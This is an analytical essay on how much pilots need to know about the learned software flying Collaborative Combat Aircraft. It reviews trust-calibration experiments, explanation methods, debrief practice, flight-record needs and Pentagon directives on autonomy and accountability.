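Engineers can still answer some questions about a learned policy truthfully by running it again with different inputs. The simplest method is to change one input and leave the others alone. Suppose the CCA makes the same turn whether its tanks are 60% or 90% full, but follows the edge if the corner stays open. Then an explanation that blames the difference between those fuel levels is false. This test can miss causes when either of two would have been enough. If the closure and a strong wind would each have produced the turn, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look irrelevant.

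A second method is to search for the smallest change that would have altered the decision. It might show that the CCA would have followed the edge if the closure had been three kilometres smaller. Engineers can confirm that the policy behaves this way by running that exact case. The finding may help the pilot anticipate the next closure, but it does not explain why three kilometres makes the difference.

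Engineers can also record the policy's choices in thousands of situations and fit a short set of rules to them. Suppose the rules match the policy 99% of the time in familiar situations and 79% of the time in unfamiliar ones. If a tenth of situations are unfamiliar, the overall match is 97%. Like a single success rate, this average hides the weaker results in unfamiliar situations, where the pilot is most likely to want an explanation. Even when the rules match the policy's choice, the policy may have reached it in another way.

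A more reliable approach is to build the reasons into the software before training it. Many learned systems estimate how good each possible action is and choose the one with the highest score. Designers can split that score into parts:

Q(o, a) = Q_area(o, a) + Q_boundary(o, a) + Q_fuel(o, a)

Here o is again the software's input and a is an action. Each Q estimates how well the action will serve one aim. Suppose the short cut scores 8 for area, −0.5 for the risk of crossing the boundary and −2 for fuel, a total of 5.5. Following the edge scores 6, −1 and −2, a total of 3. The short cut scores 2.5 points higher, with 2 points coming from area, 0.5 from the boundary risk and none from fuel.

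If the software does choose the highest total, "mainly to search more area" is a faithful reason. The estimates may still be wrong, and each comes from a network that nobody can read, so the pilot would not learn why the estimate of area searched is higher for the short cut. A vendor would also have to design the software this way, and a single combined score might perform better.

The aircraft's next move and the likely outcome are easier to provide than its reasons. Engineers can run the policy in a fast simulator, starting from the current situation and varying the wind, to see where the aircraft goes. This supplies much of what levels 1 and 3 require. The forecast is only as accurate as the simulator, but it does not depend on any account of the aircraft's reasons, so unfaithful reasons mostly affect level 2.

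### How supporters can reply

A pilot can judge a human wingman's account better than a machine's. This weakens an argument supporters sometimes make, that pilots find it useful to question one another even though people also give false reasons for what they do. Klein and colleagues observe that people often work out what a teammate is thinking from how they think themselves, and that this does not usually work with machines. If a wingman blames the sun for a late turn, every pilot can assess that excuse.

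A better reply is to let the software give a reason only when that reason comes from the planner's scores or engineers have a way to test it. Otherwise, the software would report that no reason is available. That report would be useful because the pilot would learn that the decision came from a part of the software that nobody can yet explain.

The pilot can also check announced intentions. If a CCA announces its next move 100 times and follows through on 98 of them, she has a fairly good idea of how far to rely on the announcements. She cannot check a stated reason by watching the aircraft, since two different reasons may lead to the same turn.

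Robotics researchers call a robot's movement legible when it makes the robot's intention obvious. A CCA could make a turn legible by beginning it early and sharply, and then it might not need to send the pilot a message. But an enemy could read the same movement, and a pilot dozens of miles away sees the CCA only as a symbol on a screen.

The National Academies argue that people who receive explanations from a machine should also be able to direct it. That ability matters most when the software can't provide a trustworthy explanation. The pilot can still correct the CCA by telling it to follow the edge, as long as it responds quickly and does not return to the short cut on the next lap.

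## What happens when operators are shown more

The three positions imply different results for experiments that show operators more information. If a pilot only needs to know what the aircraft will do, extra information should take up her attention without improving her choices. If she also needs to know its limits or its reasons, she should choose better when shown them. But most experiments have measured how much people trust a machine or how often they follow it, and neither measure shows whether they follow it when they should.

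### How to score reliance

Suppose an aid makes 50 recommendations and 40 of them are right. An operator who accepts everything gets 40 correct outcomes. A more selective operator rejects eight of the ten errors, but also four good recommendations. If rejecting an error always leads to the correct outcome and rejecting a good recommendation never does, she gets

36 + 8 = 44

She accepted only 38 recommendations, so a count of acceptances would show that she relied on the aid less, and a survey would probably show that she trusted it less. But accepting fewer recommendations doesn't in itself improve an operator's decisions. An operator who accepted 38 at random would accept about 30 good ones and 8 errors, and would get about 33 correct outcomes. To distinguish her from that operator, researchers have to count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately, which they can do only if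 the aid is sometimes wrong.

The selective operator also spent time to get the four extra correct outcomes. If she read a four-second message with each recommendation, she spent 200 seconds reading, or 50 seconds per extra correct outcome. With 14-second messages, she would spend almost three minutes per extra correct outcome.

The right amount of reliance also depends on how well the operator does the task herself. In *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a presentation for the software company SoarTech, Taylor (2022) borrows a definition that compares three probabilities: the machine's chance of success (P_auto), the operator's chance of success by hand (P_man), and her estimate of P_auto (P_trust).

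- Over-trust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto
- Under-trust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto

The invented CCA succeeds in 59% of unfamiliar tasks, and its pilot succeeds in 90% of them. If she thinks the software succeeds in 95%, she over-trusts it and leaves it a task she should take over. If she thinks it succeeds in 75%, she still overestimates it, but the mistake does no harm because she still takes over.

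### DARPA's measurements in the air

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme is best known for software that dogfights, but it also set out to measure trust. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019) described this as an aim at the programme's launch. In Aerospace America, writers including an F-16 pilot later called it the programme's real, if obscured, goal. CSET found in 2021 that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI directly studied trust between people and machines.

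CSET lists three common ways to measure trust: surveys, behaviour and physical signs such as brain activity. The DARPA programme used all three. SoarTech led the work, with support from partners including Collins Aerospace and the University of Iowa. Test pilots flew in the university's L-29, a two-seat jet trainer with sensors in the cockpit. According to *Automating Flight Control*, the AI generated commands and a safety pilot carried them out.

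*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes a live-flight study with nine evaluation pilots and nine short combat scenarios. The autonomy manoeuvred the pilot's own aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot monitored it and worked on a separate task as a mission manager. The researchers recorded how often pilots disengaged the autonomy, how they divided their glances between it and other things, and how hard they were working. They checked these signs of trust against questionnaires.

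This lets researchers follow trust during a fight without stopping to ask about it. But a count of disengagements, like a count of acceptances, doesn't show whether the pilot's decisions were right. A pilot who took over twice may have prevented two collisions or spoiled two good attacks. Similarly, a pilot who rarely looked at the autonomy may have trusted it or just been busy. Highland and colleagues left for later work the task of sorting the trust they measured into appropriate trust, over-trust and under-trust.

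Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* reported that the next step was to compare pilots' trust with what the dogfighting software could do, and then correct that trust. Taylor describes three cues for this purpose, which SoarTech showed to pilots in a virtual reality headset. The first showed whether the software judged the aircraft's position to be offensive, neutral or defensive. The second gave the estimated chance of winning within the next 30 seconds, and the third indicated the direction and force of the coming manoeuvre.

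The cues roughly match the three kinds of knowledge. A manoeuvre warning helps the pilot predict the aircraft, the estimated chance of winning indicates how capable it is at that moment, and the software's assessment of the situation shows a small part of its reasoning. Pilots found the situation cue useful, though some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to calculate, and the manoeuvre warning was not fully working in time for the evaluation, so the trial cannot show which kind of information is most valuable.

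In the trial, the software reassessed the fight several times a second, faster than people could follow, so SoarTech had to slow the display down. A pilot who reads that she is winning may therefore be reading an assessment that the software has already revised.

Taylor also draws on two older experiments that did find better-calibrated trust. In 2006 McGuirl and Sarter found that people who were shown a system's changing confidence in its ability to do its task calibrated their trust better than people who knew only its overall reliability. In 2020 Okamura and Yamada tested four kinds of cue that alert users when their trust needs correcting, and all four worked better than no cue. Okamura and Yamada recommend showing such cues only when trust is clearly too high or too low, which is close to what some of SoarTech's pilots asked for.

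The newest result comes from *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, which DARPA's programme partly funded. Smith and Schnell put pilots through live combat manoeuvres in which control by autonomous agents was simulated. The pilots had to watch the autonomy while doing other combat tasks, and they flew with and without a system designed to help them divide their attention between the two. With the system, they performed better, reported more trust and had a lower workload.

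This suggests that extra help need not mean extra work, because a well-timed prompt to check the autonomy can spare a pilot from watching it constantly. The result is weaker evidence about transparency, since the system addressed where pilots directed their attention rather than what they knew about the software's limits or reasons. Higher trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agents too little before.

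### When the recommendations are wrong

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) describes another experiment, which deliberately misled people in charge of simulated CCAs. The 28 participants each flew four missions against enemy air defences in an F-16 simulator, directing four CCAs from a tablet. Half had flown military aircraft, including the F-16, the F-35 and the Apache helicopter, and averaged about 1,600 flying hours. The other half had little or no flying experience.

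Each mission contained five radar signals that could come from real targets or decoys. The tablet combined the CCAs' sensor data into a confidence score for each signal, and a score above 80% amounted to a recommendation to attack. The scores were all accurate in one mission and all misleading in another. In the other two, the researchers switched between accurate and misleading scores after the third signal. Participants could check a score by opening the data from individual aircraft, and they learned after each decision whether they had been right.

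On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.82 in missions that began with good scores and 2.37 in those that began with bad ones. The switch after the third signal made no significant difference to trust. An operator whose trust doesn't change after the first three signals will tend to follow two bad recommendations at the end of one mission and reject two good ones at the end of another. However, two signals are not much evidence for changing one's mind, and participants seemed to judge the system afresh in each new mission. Scielzo and Lin think they may have done so because the system's accuracy was so unpredictable overall.

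The trust participants reported during a mission did not significantly predict how accurately they told targets from decoys. Trust measured by a longer questionnaire after each mission did, with a correlation of 0.41. But bad scores lower both trust and accuracy, so the two would be correlated even if trust did not affect participants' decisions.

The researchers varied the accuracy of the scores but gave everyone the same displays, so their results cannot show whether the option to inspect the data behind each score helped. The option was not enough to protect participants from misleading scores, which led them to identify significantly fewer signals correctly. Having a CCA report how confident it is carries a similar risk, since a pilot may do worse with a wrong confidence figure than with none.

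The military pilots also scored higher than the novices on a general measure of willingness to trust technology. The pilots' average age was 50 and the novices' was 33, so the difference may come from age rather than flying experience. Either way, the difference is a reason to be cautious about experiments that use students in place of pilots.

### Seventeen earlier experiments

Most of the experiments that varied the amount of information are older. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 of them, published up to January 2021. About half used Chen and colleagues' three-level model to design their displays. The review found an overall trend in favour of transparency, though its counts were more mixed.

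Nine of the 17 experiments measured situation awareness. Two found a general improvement, one found that people understood and anticipated events better, two had mixed results and four found no effect. Workload rose in only two experiments, one in which people's eyes rested longer on the display and one in which they had more text to read. The other experiments that reported workload found no change or a reduction.

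The best evidence for transparency comes from experiments in which an operator accepts or rejects a machine's proposals. In three of these, operators accepted more of the good proposals and rejected more of the bad ones when they were shown more. This improvement takes an operator from 40 correct outcomes to 44. No study in the review found that transparency made such decisions less accurate, and none of the accept-or-reject experiments found that it increased workload.

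The reviewers report that every experiment added information in steps, so each display contained everything in the one before it. This design can show whether reasons help someone who already knows what the machine is doing, but it cannot test the display that Chen and colleagues suggested for hurried operators, which leaves out the reasons.

Besides judging proposals, a CCA pilot assigns tasks and then mostly supervises them. During supervision, the effect of showing operators more depends on what they are supervising. Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear power plant operators. The first two added information about automation that controlled individual components, with some of it shown next to those components on the screen. Operators reacted faster and found the work less demanding. In the third experiment, a single automated agent started up the whole plant,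 and separate displays showed its past and current activities. Operators reported that the displays did not improve their situation awareness or workload, and they noticed fewer problems with the plant than they did without them.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays attracted too much attention, or that operators could not monitor the agent and the plant at once. A CCA's mission software seems more like the agent that ran the whole plant than a controller for one valve. Pilots in the CCA programme have also used a separate tablet, so they too may focus on the autonomous aircraft and miss what is happening in the fight.

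Only one of the 17 experiments involved an automated wingman. Participants watched it counter surface-to-air missiles, and their workload fell when it announced that it would support them or correct their mistakes. They never had to take over, so the experiment could not test whether they would do so at the right time.

Twelve of the 17 experiments recruited non-experts, typically students or local residents. Four recruited experts, who were nuclear operators in one experiment, airline pilots in another and car drivers in the other two. None of these four had a military setting, though nine of the 17 did. Each experiment had between 10 and 176 participants.

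### A success rate compared with a reason

The NASA experiment with airline pilots, included in the review, comes closest to comparing capability transparency with process transparency. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues asked 12 pilots to act as ground controllers who find new airports for aircraft that cannot land at their destinations. Most of the pilots were very experienced, and two-thirds had some military flying experience. Each handled six scenarios with six aircraft per scenario, under time pressure, using software that recommended a runway.

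The pilots saw three versions of the software. The basic version gave the recommendation and facts about the runway. Another added the chance of landing at the first attempt, for example 55%. The fullest version also explained which factors during the flight, approach and landing had led to that figure. In all three, pilots could look up the information the software had used.

Pilots reported the least trust in the basic version and the most in the fullest one, which showed both a success rate and reasons. With the basic version, they looked up the weather or the approach chart behind a recommendation 62–65% of the time, compared with 28–44% for the two versions that showed the success rate. Adding reasons to the success rate increased reported trust but made no significant difference to how often pilots checked the advice.

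When the recommended landing was likely to succeed, showing participants the success rate cut how often they searched for other airports from 74% of cases to 38%. When the landing was risky, they kept searching about three-quarters of the time, whichever version they had. They seem to have believed the software's estimate of the risk, but not that it had found the best runway.

The abstract says that agreement with the software rose with transparency, but the paper's statistical test found no significant effect. Agreement was high with every version.

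An even greater limitation is that the software always recommended the best option by its own calculation. The pilots had no planted errors to reject, so nobody can tell whether they checked less because they had learned when checking was unnecessary or because they had become complacent. Suppose the software made 100 errors, and pilots checked bad recommendations as often as good ones and spotted every error they checked. If their checking rate fell from 63% to 37%, they would catch 37 errors instead of 63, so their decisions would get worse even as their trust increased.

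### The trade-off between understanding and workload

If extra information takes up attention, a designer will want to leave out the parts that help least. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) tested a mathematical way of doing this in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. They applied it to explanations of a system's reward function, which defines the system's goal by giving each situation a score.

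The method compresses the details of a situation, X, into a smaller number of groups, Z. It tries to keep whatever helps a person predict the reward, Y, and throws away the rest. It does this by maximising

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

I(Y; Z) measures how much information the groups carry about the reward. I(X; Z), which the researchers call complexity, measures how much detail the groups keep about the situation. Both are in bits, where one bit distinguishes two equally likely groups. The designer chooses β, and a larger β produces a simpler explanation. To judge the result, the researchers also calculated its distortion, the average squared error of the best possible predictions of the reward from the groups.

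An invented example shows how the two quantities differ. Suppose a CCA's patrol area has four quarters, and its software assigns a value of 10 to searching the north-west quarter, 9 to the north-east, 2 to the south-west and 1 to the south-east. A display could show the pilot these values in several ways.

| What the display shows | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| One average for the whole area | 0 bits | 16.25 |
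| One average for the west, one for the east | 1 bit | 16 |
| One average for the north, one for the south | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| A value for each quarter | 2 bits | 0 |

When the area is split into north and south, the operator can learn nearly everything about the software's objectives. A west-east split gives her just as much to read but almost no information about them. Showing all four values doubles the complexity and adds very little information.

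Sanneman and colleagues tested whether people respond to these quantities as the theory predicts. One group of 51 people saw coloured maps of a five-by-five grid, divided into one to eight regions. Another 47 saw similar maps for a task about collecting coloured samples. Some maps grouped squares or colours by reward, and others grouped them by something irrelevant, such as horizontal position, so equally complex maps could differ greatly in distortion. To measure understanding, the researchers asked participants to rank features by importance and draw the best path. Participants then rated their workload on a standard questionnaire.

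Participants' understanding fell as distortion increased. In the two versions of the grid task, the correlation between distortion and correct ranking was −0.83 and −0.97. In the sample task it was weaker, at −0.47 and −0.40, and distortion had no significant effect on how well people chose a path. The researchers think this may be partly because participants saw the explanation apart from the grid where they had to use it. The nuclear operators also did worst when information about the automation was on separate displays.

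The link between complexity and workload was much weaker. The correlation was 0.53 in one version of the grid task, but in the other three cases it was between 0.18 and 0.24 and not statistically significant. The link became significant when the researchers combined the two versions of each task and allowed for differences between individuals. The experiment therefore supports a trade-off, but the evidence that badly chosen explanations fail to inform people is stronger than the evidence that complex ones add to their workload.

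These participants were civilians recruited online, who had no time limit and no other tasks. A pilot in combat has much less attention to spare, so the same extra detail might burden her more. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues warn that a heavy workload can lead operators to rely on a system they shouldn't trust. If so, an explanation that is too long could cause the over-reliance it was meant to prevent.

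The researchers acknowledge that the method also needs the true reward function. Engineers know what objective they set when they trained a CCA's software, but the learned policy may pursue it in ways they did not intend. A map of the objective would then show the pilot what the aircraft was trained to achieve, but its actions could still surprise her.

### What each position gains and loses

People who think predictability is enough can cite the nuclear operators who noticed less when they had more to watch, and the NASA pilots whose checking hardly changed when they saw reasons. They can also object that the experiments were too short to be a fair test. Pilots have months of flying to learn what their aircraft will do, whereas Scielzo and Lin's participants had two hours in total and Sanneman and colleagues' had less than half an hour on average. A display may help a newcomer a great deal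 and an experienced pilot hardly at all. But none of these studies tested that, and the experiments with proposals are evidence against the claim that more information only distracts.

Some of the most direct evidence supports the view that pilots need to know what the system can do. McGuirl and Sarter's result is consistent with pilots needing to know how well the software performs in the situation at hand. In NASA's experiment, a single percentage changed where pilots spent their effort. But the benefit depends heavily on the figure being right. The CCA simulator showed how much damage false confidence can do, and SoarTech struggled to calculate a chance of winning even for a duel between two aircraft.

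Supporters of process transparency can cite the experiments in which people sorted good proposals from bad ones more accurately, since many of the displays included reasons. They have less evidence that reasons help in flight. Military pilots have flown with cues and attention aids, and have checked sensor data in a simulator, but none of these experiments compared how often they correctly overruled a CCA with and without its reasons. NASA's software could give true reasons because it calculated risk from a known list of factors. A learned policy's reasons aren't guaranteed to be true, but pilots might trust them just as much.

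## Who needs to know what, and when

In most of these experiments, one operator used one display. An air force divides the work among more people and over far more time. Engineers may spend weeks with a new version of the software, a commander has perhaps an hour to brief a mission, and a pilot may have six seconds to judge a turn. People who seem to disagree about what the pilot needs are sometimes thinking of different moments. Jbeily, for instance, wanted consistent behaviour in the air and the reasons for it in the debrief.

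### Testing and accreditation

Engineers and test pilots work with a new version of the software before any squadron receives it. On the Mitchell Institute podcast, Benitez of Shield AI divided their work into three parts. In verification, they check that the software was built correctly, and in validation, that it is the right software for the job. Accreditation determines whether the software is acceptable to its end user.

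Suppose the specification requires a CCA to stay inside its area and search as much of it as possible each hour. Software that cuts across a closed corner passes verification. It may still fail validation if the squadron wanted an aircraft that watches the new edge. Software that passes both could still be unacceptable in an average squadron, where about half the pilots are inexperienced, as the podcast's host, Heather Penney, pointed out.

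Testers need process transparency more than anyone else does, and they have time to stop, change something and run the same case again. If a CCA strays outside a five-sided area once, the cause might be the fifth corner, which would affect every five-sided area, or a gust of wind, which might never matter again. Testers need to know which it was to decide which tests to repeat.

### Training and mission planning

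Squadron pilots, their instructors and the mission commander decide which tasks to give the CCAs and what to do if the plan fails. They have weeks for training but little time on the day of the mission. According to Benitez, a typical military flight briefing lasts 60 to 65 minutes. That is too short to cover everything, so crews follow written standards for anything the leader leaves out.

A CCA would also need a written standard, and it would have to match the software version. If the leader spent ten minutes explaining each of four CCAs, that would take up 40 minutes of an hour-long briefing. She could instead mention only the exceptions, such as "this version turns early in areas with more than four corners, and today's area has five". That gives everyone in the room a prediction and a limit without requiring them to know how the software ranks its routes.

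The commander is deciding how much risk to accept over a mission or a campaign, so he needs figures from many flights and needs to know which conditions they cover. Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that as vendors change their software, the service will learn how the changes affect the CCA, the pilot directing it and how the service trains crews. That work had not yet begun when he spoke.

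### The seconds of a fight

In the air, the pilot often has no engineer to ask. She has to decide whether to let the CCA continue, redirect it or stop it. If it turns towards her from three kilometres away and each aircraft is flying at 250 metres per second, they will meet in six seconds. A message that takes four seconds to read would leave her two seconds to act. She needs to know immediately where the CCA is going and how to stop it, but she can find out later why it turned.

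But on a quiet patrol, a reason is useful to her, because she may have several minutes to notice that the CCA is prioritizing saving time over watching the edge, and to change that priority. So part of the disagreement over cockpit displays is about when to show a reason, and a designer could settle that part by letting the pilot call one up when she has time.

### Why a debrief turns on "why"

Ray O'Mara, the former F-15 pilot on the podcast, gave the debrief a single purpose, to improve future performance. He described roughly these steps:

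1. Reconstruct what happened, from start-up to landing.
2. Compare it with what the crew planned in the briefing.
3. Find the points where the two diverged.
4. Find out why, and whether the divergence was appropriate.

A wingman may have been right to depart from the plan, or everyone may have followed a bad plan.

Most of the learning comes from the fourth step, because the same mistake can need different remedies. Benitez sorts errors into perception, decision and action. Suppose a human wingman cuts a corner and leaves the new edge unwatched. He may not have heard about the closure, may have heard but judged the short cut better, or may have meant to follow the edge but flown the wrong heading. The squadron would change its radio procedure in the first case, teach tactics in the second and practise navigation in the third. His track on the map is the same in all three cases, so "why did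 you do that?" is the central question.

The cause of an outcome may come well before it. Benitez gave the example of a pilot who dies or runs out of missiles because of something that happened five and a half minutes earlier, with four other conditions contributing. Instructors need years of experience to work out such causes in front of a crowd.

Crews have hours to debrief, but O'Mara said that a four-against-four exercise makes the day more than 12 hours long, so pilots are tired and hungry when they reach the important lessons. Better recordings have helped. When the F-15E got digital recorders, each jet produced eight screens of data, or 32 for a flight of four. Benitez found that debriefs became more efficient because instructors knew which screen to open and when, although people had expected the debriefs to be endless.

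### Putting the question to a machine

Designers divide mission software into perception, cognition and action, which roughly match Benitez's three kinds of error. The crew can therefore ask much the same questions about a CCA. They could use the language model that Jensen wants for debriefs to get answers for a particular time and place.

Asking about one time and place could produce a true answer that misses the root cause. Suppose someone asks why the third CCA left the edge unwatched at 10:12. The model correctly answers that the aircraft had no record of the closure. But the root cause is that the first CCA failed to pass the message on at 10:06. A good instructor would keep asking, but a crew that treated the first answer as final would miss the earlier failure.

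Benitez of Shield AI described three tiers of debrief based on recorded data, ranging from detailed logs for engineers to a debrief for operators. The company was experimenting with a tool for the middle tier, for crews who need more than an ordinary replay but less than the engineering logs. The tool analyses message traffic to establish what information each CCA had and when. It can also show the software's behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions that determines what the software does. The crew might see notice of the closure arrive and the software switch from a branch for routine patrol to one for replanning.

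This gives a real reason for any choice the tree makes. But Benitez also said that Shield AI uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) where it makes sense. If a learned policy picks the route within a branch, the tree shows only that the policy picked it.

For the near future, Benitez expects a company representative to sit in the debrief as a kind of translator. The pilot would ask "CCA One" whether it saw something, and the representative would look it up and answer for the aircraft. Penney thought this could become a new specialty within the Air Force. O'Mara agreed that pilots should not be the ones to analyse behaviour trees.

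A translator can admit that he doesn't know, and a pilot can press him in ways she may not think to press a language model. But he works for the vendor, which gets its full licence fee only if operators are satisfied, so he has some interest in giving a flattering answer. An Air Force specialist would not have that conflict.

Benitez noted that a CCA can't apply a lesson from the debrief until its next software update. Until then, the pilot has to work around the mistake, perhaps by ordering the aircraft to follow the edge. The update corrects every CCA, which Penney saw as a great advantage because one squadron's problems can lead to improvements across the whole fleet.

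She was less sure about giving crews a finished reconstruction. Pilots who work out for themselves what went wrong may learn to recognise the same chain of events in the air. O'Mara replied that the Air Force should decide based on evidence, and that an old habit may not be what makes pilots good.

### Records that would let a crew check the answer

An explanation of a past turn is worth little if nobody can check it. The basic check is to run the decision again, by giving the recorded inputs o to the same policy π_θ and seeing whether it returns the recorded action a. For that, the Air Force would have to keep:

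- the exact software version, including θ, and any settings for that mission
- the inputs as the software received them, with times, including the pilot's orders and messages from other aircraft
- anything the software remembered from earlier moments, and any random draw it made
- the command it issued, and whether the flight autonomy or a safety monitor changed it
- what the pilot's display showed at that moment
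- the question put to the language model, its answer and the log entries behind it

If the rerun gives a different action, something is missing from the record and the explanation has no firm basis. If it gives the same action, engineers can then change the inputs to test whether the stated reason affected the action.

The amount of data depends on whether the aircraft records the policy's inputs or the camera images they are derived from. If the policy takes in 1,000 four-byte numbers ten times a second, recording them takes 144 megabytes an hour, which fits easily on an ordinary memory card. If the aircraft instead saves a one-megapixel black-and-white image ten times a second, it needs 36 gigabytes an hour, 250 times as much. With only the smaller record, the crew can check how the policy responded to its inputs, but not how the software derived those inputs from the images. They might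 see that the software placed an intruder in the wrong position but be unable to find out why.

Col. Helfrich told the Air & Space Forces Association panel that even the simulator records pilots use in virtual debriefs do not capture everything. For real flights, he wants to send debrief data to the developers and get updates back, and his team has included the necessary digital infrastructure in its cost estimates from the start. Shannon Pallone of the Space Force warned on the same panel that nobody has the storage or bandwidth to keep all data everywhere. Somebody will therefore have to choose what to record before knowing which of the aircraft's turns the crew will ask about.

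A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must also review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Investigators could use these records to help trace how a fault got into the code, but would still need a flight log to find out what the aircraft did as a result.

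### What the Pentagon's rules require

The main American rule on the subject is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers both autonomous weapon systems, which once activated can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A CCA whose pilot picks every target would seem to be semi-autonomous. It would then not need the review by senior officials that most autonomous weapons need, but the rules on design, testing and training would still apply. An unarmed CCA, on a reconnaissance flight for example, falls outside the directive.

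The directive has separate requirements for designers, for the cockpit and for training.

- **Design:** technologies and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that suits the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of outside interference.
- **Interface:** it must be readily understandable to trained operators, give "transparent feedback on system status" and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
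- **Training:** the services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, and must review training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of its autonomy in realistic conditions, including enemy action.

"Explainable by" means that some person must be able to explain the technology, not that the aircraft must explain itself. The operator gets transparency about the system's status, but not reasons for each decision. Together with the training rule, this comes close to giving engineers process transparency and pilots capability transparency. The word "functioning" implies a little more, though a short lesson on the software's inputs and training might be enough.

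The directive also applies the department's five AI principles from February 2020. Under the responsible principle, personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. The equitable principle commits the department to minimising unintended bias. The reliable principle calls for well-defined uses and for testing within those uses throughout the system's life. The governable principle calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

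The traceable principle bears most directly on the pilot. It requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", and methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation to be transparent and auditable. The directive's glossary defines neither "relevant" nor "appropriate", so a service could arguably comply by giving all of this information to its engineers and only a half-hour lecture to its pilots.

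KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. The office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about six tenets from a 2021 memo. Most projects had taken at least first steps toward following them. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers. The Pentagon office that helps teach the guidelines had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

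Section 3 of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, which set the deadline at 3 September, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) suggests that the update could signal a major policy change. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for fielded systems to be robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. That standard would not by itself give pilots more insight, because a pilot can steer and control an aircraft without knowing why it acts as it does.

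### Answering for what the aircraft did

A pilot can answer for a CCA by giving an account of what happened or by accepting blame for it. Good records may let her squadron give the account even if she does not understand the software. Whether she deserves blame depends on what she knew, or should have known, when she gave the order.

Under the 2023 directive, people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. That spreads responsibility beyond the cockpit without setting out how to divide the blame. Suppose a CCA crosses into closed airspace and an airliner has to swerve. The fault could lie with several people:

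- The briefing warned about five-sided areas, and the pilot sent the CCA into one without watching it.
- The commander knew of the weakness and left it out of the briefing.
- The officials who accredited the software accepted it for any shape of area, although testers had tried only rectangles.
- An update the night before introduced the fault, and the people who released it had not repeated the tests.

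To take proper care in these four cases, the pilot needed to know what the aircraft was fit to do, which order it was following, whether it had sent a warning and how to stop it. She did not need to know how the policy calculated its turn in any of them. The investigators need to know more than the pilot did, because they cannot tell the four cases apart until they know why the aircraft turned.

It is harder to judge a pilot who saw the early turn, had time to stop it and let it continue because the software's unexpected actions usually turn out well. Her decision may have been reasonable despite the bad outcome. To judge her fairly, the investigators would need to know how often such turns had been right before and what her display showed.

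The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the June memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. Civilian engineers at the software companies are not in that chain. The September instruction holds developers accountable for code they produce with AI, but a commander could still have to answer for a fault that only a contractor could have found.

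The pilot's part could also change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, states that the revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If CCAs came to work as the doctrine describes, a pilot who now has to approve an attack would instead have to stop a bad one in time. If she were too busy to look, the attack would go ahead, whereas now it would not. It would also be much less clear that she had decided anything.

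### When the software changes or the link fails

Engineers can know some things on the pilot's behalf, but only if she gets the information she needs before she flies. Frequent updates make that harder, and if a new version arrives every week, she can't get to know it by flying with it. A pilot who flies with a CCA twice a week gets 12 sorties with each version if updates come every six weeks, six if they come every three weeks and two if they come weekly. Even if every sortie goes well, 12 sorties rule out only failure rates above about 22% at 95% confidence, while six rule out only rates above about 39% and two only rates above about 78%.

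The fleet as a whole does only slightly better. If 150 aircraft each flew two sorties in a week on the same version without a failure, those 300 sorties would be barely enough to show a failure rate below 1%, and the next version would be arriving by then.

Engineers would have to tell pilots what has changed in a new version. They could run recorded inputs from old flights through it and list the decisions that come out differently. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 do, and 160 of those are in areas with more than four corners. An instructor could explain that pattern in one sentence at the morning briefing, but the other 40 differences may follow no pattern that anyone can put in a sentence. The recorded inputs also stop applying after the first different turn, because the aircraft would have been somewhere else, so engineers would have to continue those flights in a simulator.

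Directive 3000.09 requires some of this work. After a system's first operational tests, further changes must be tested appropriately to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features, with automated tools wherever feasible. Testers must also identify new operating states and "other relevant changes". A new mode is easy to spot in software with a fixed list of modes. But retraining a learned policy may change what the aircraft does within each mode without changing the list, so whether testers identify such a change may depend on what they count as relevant.

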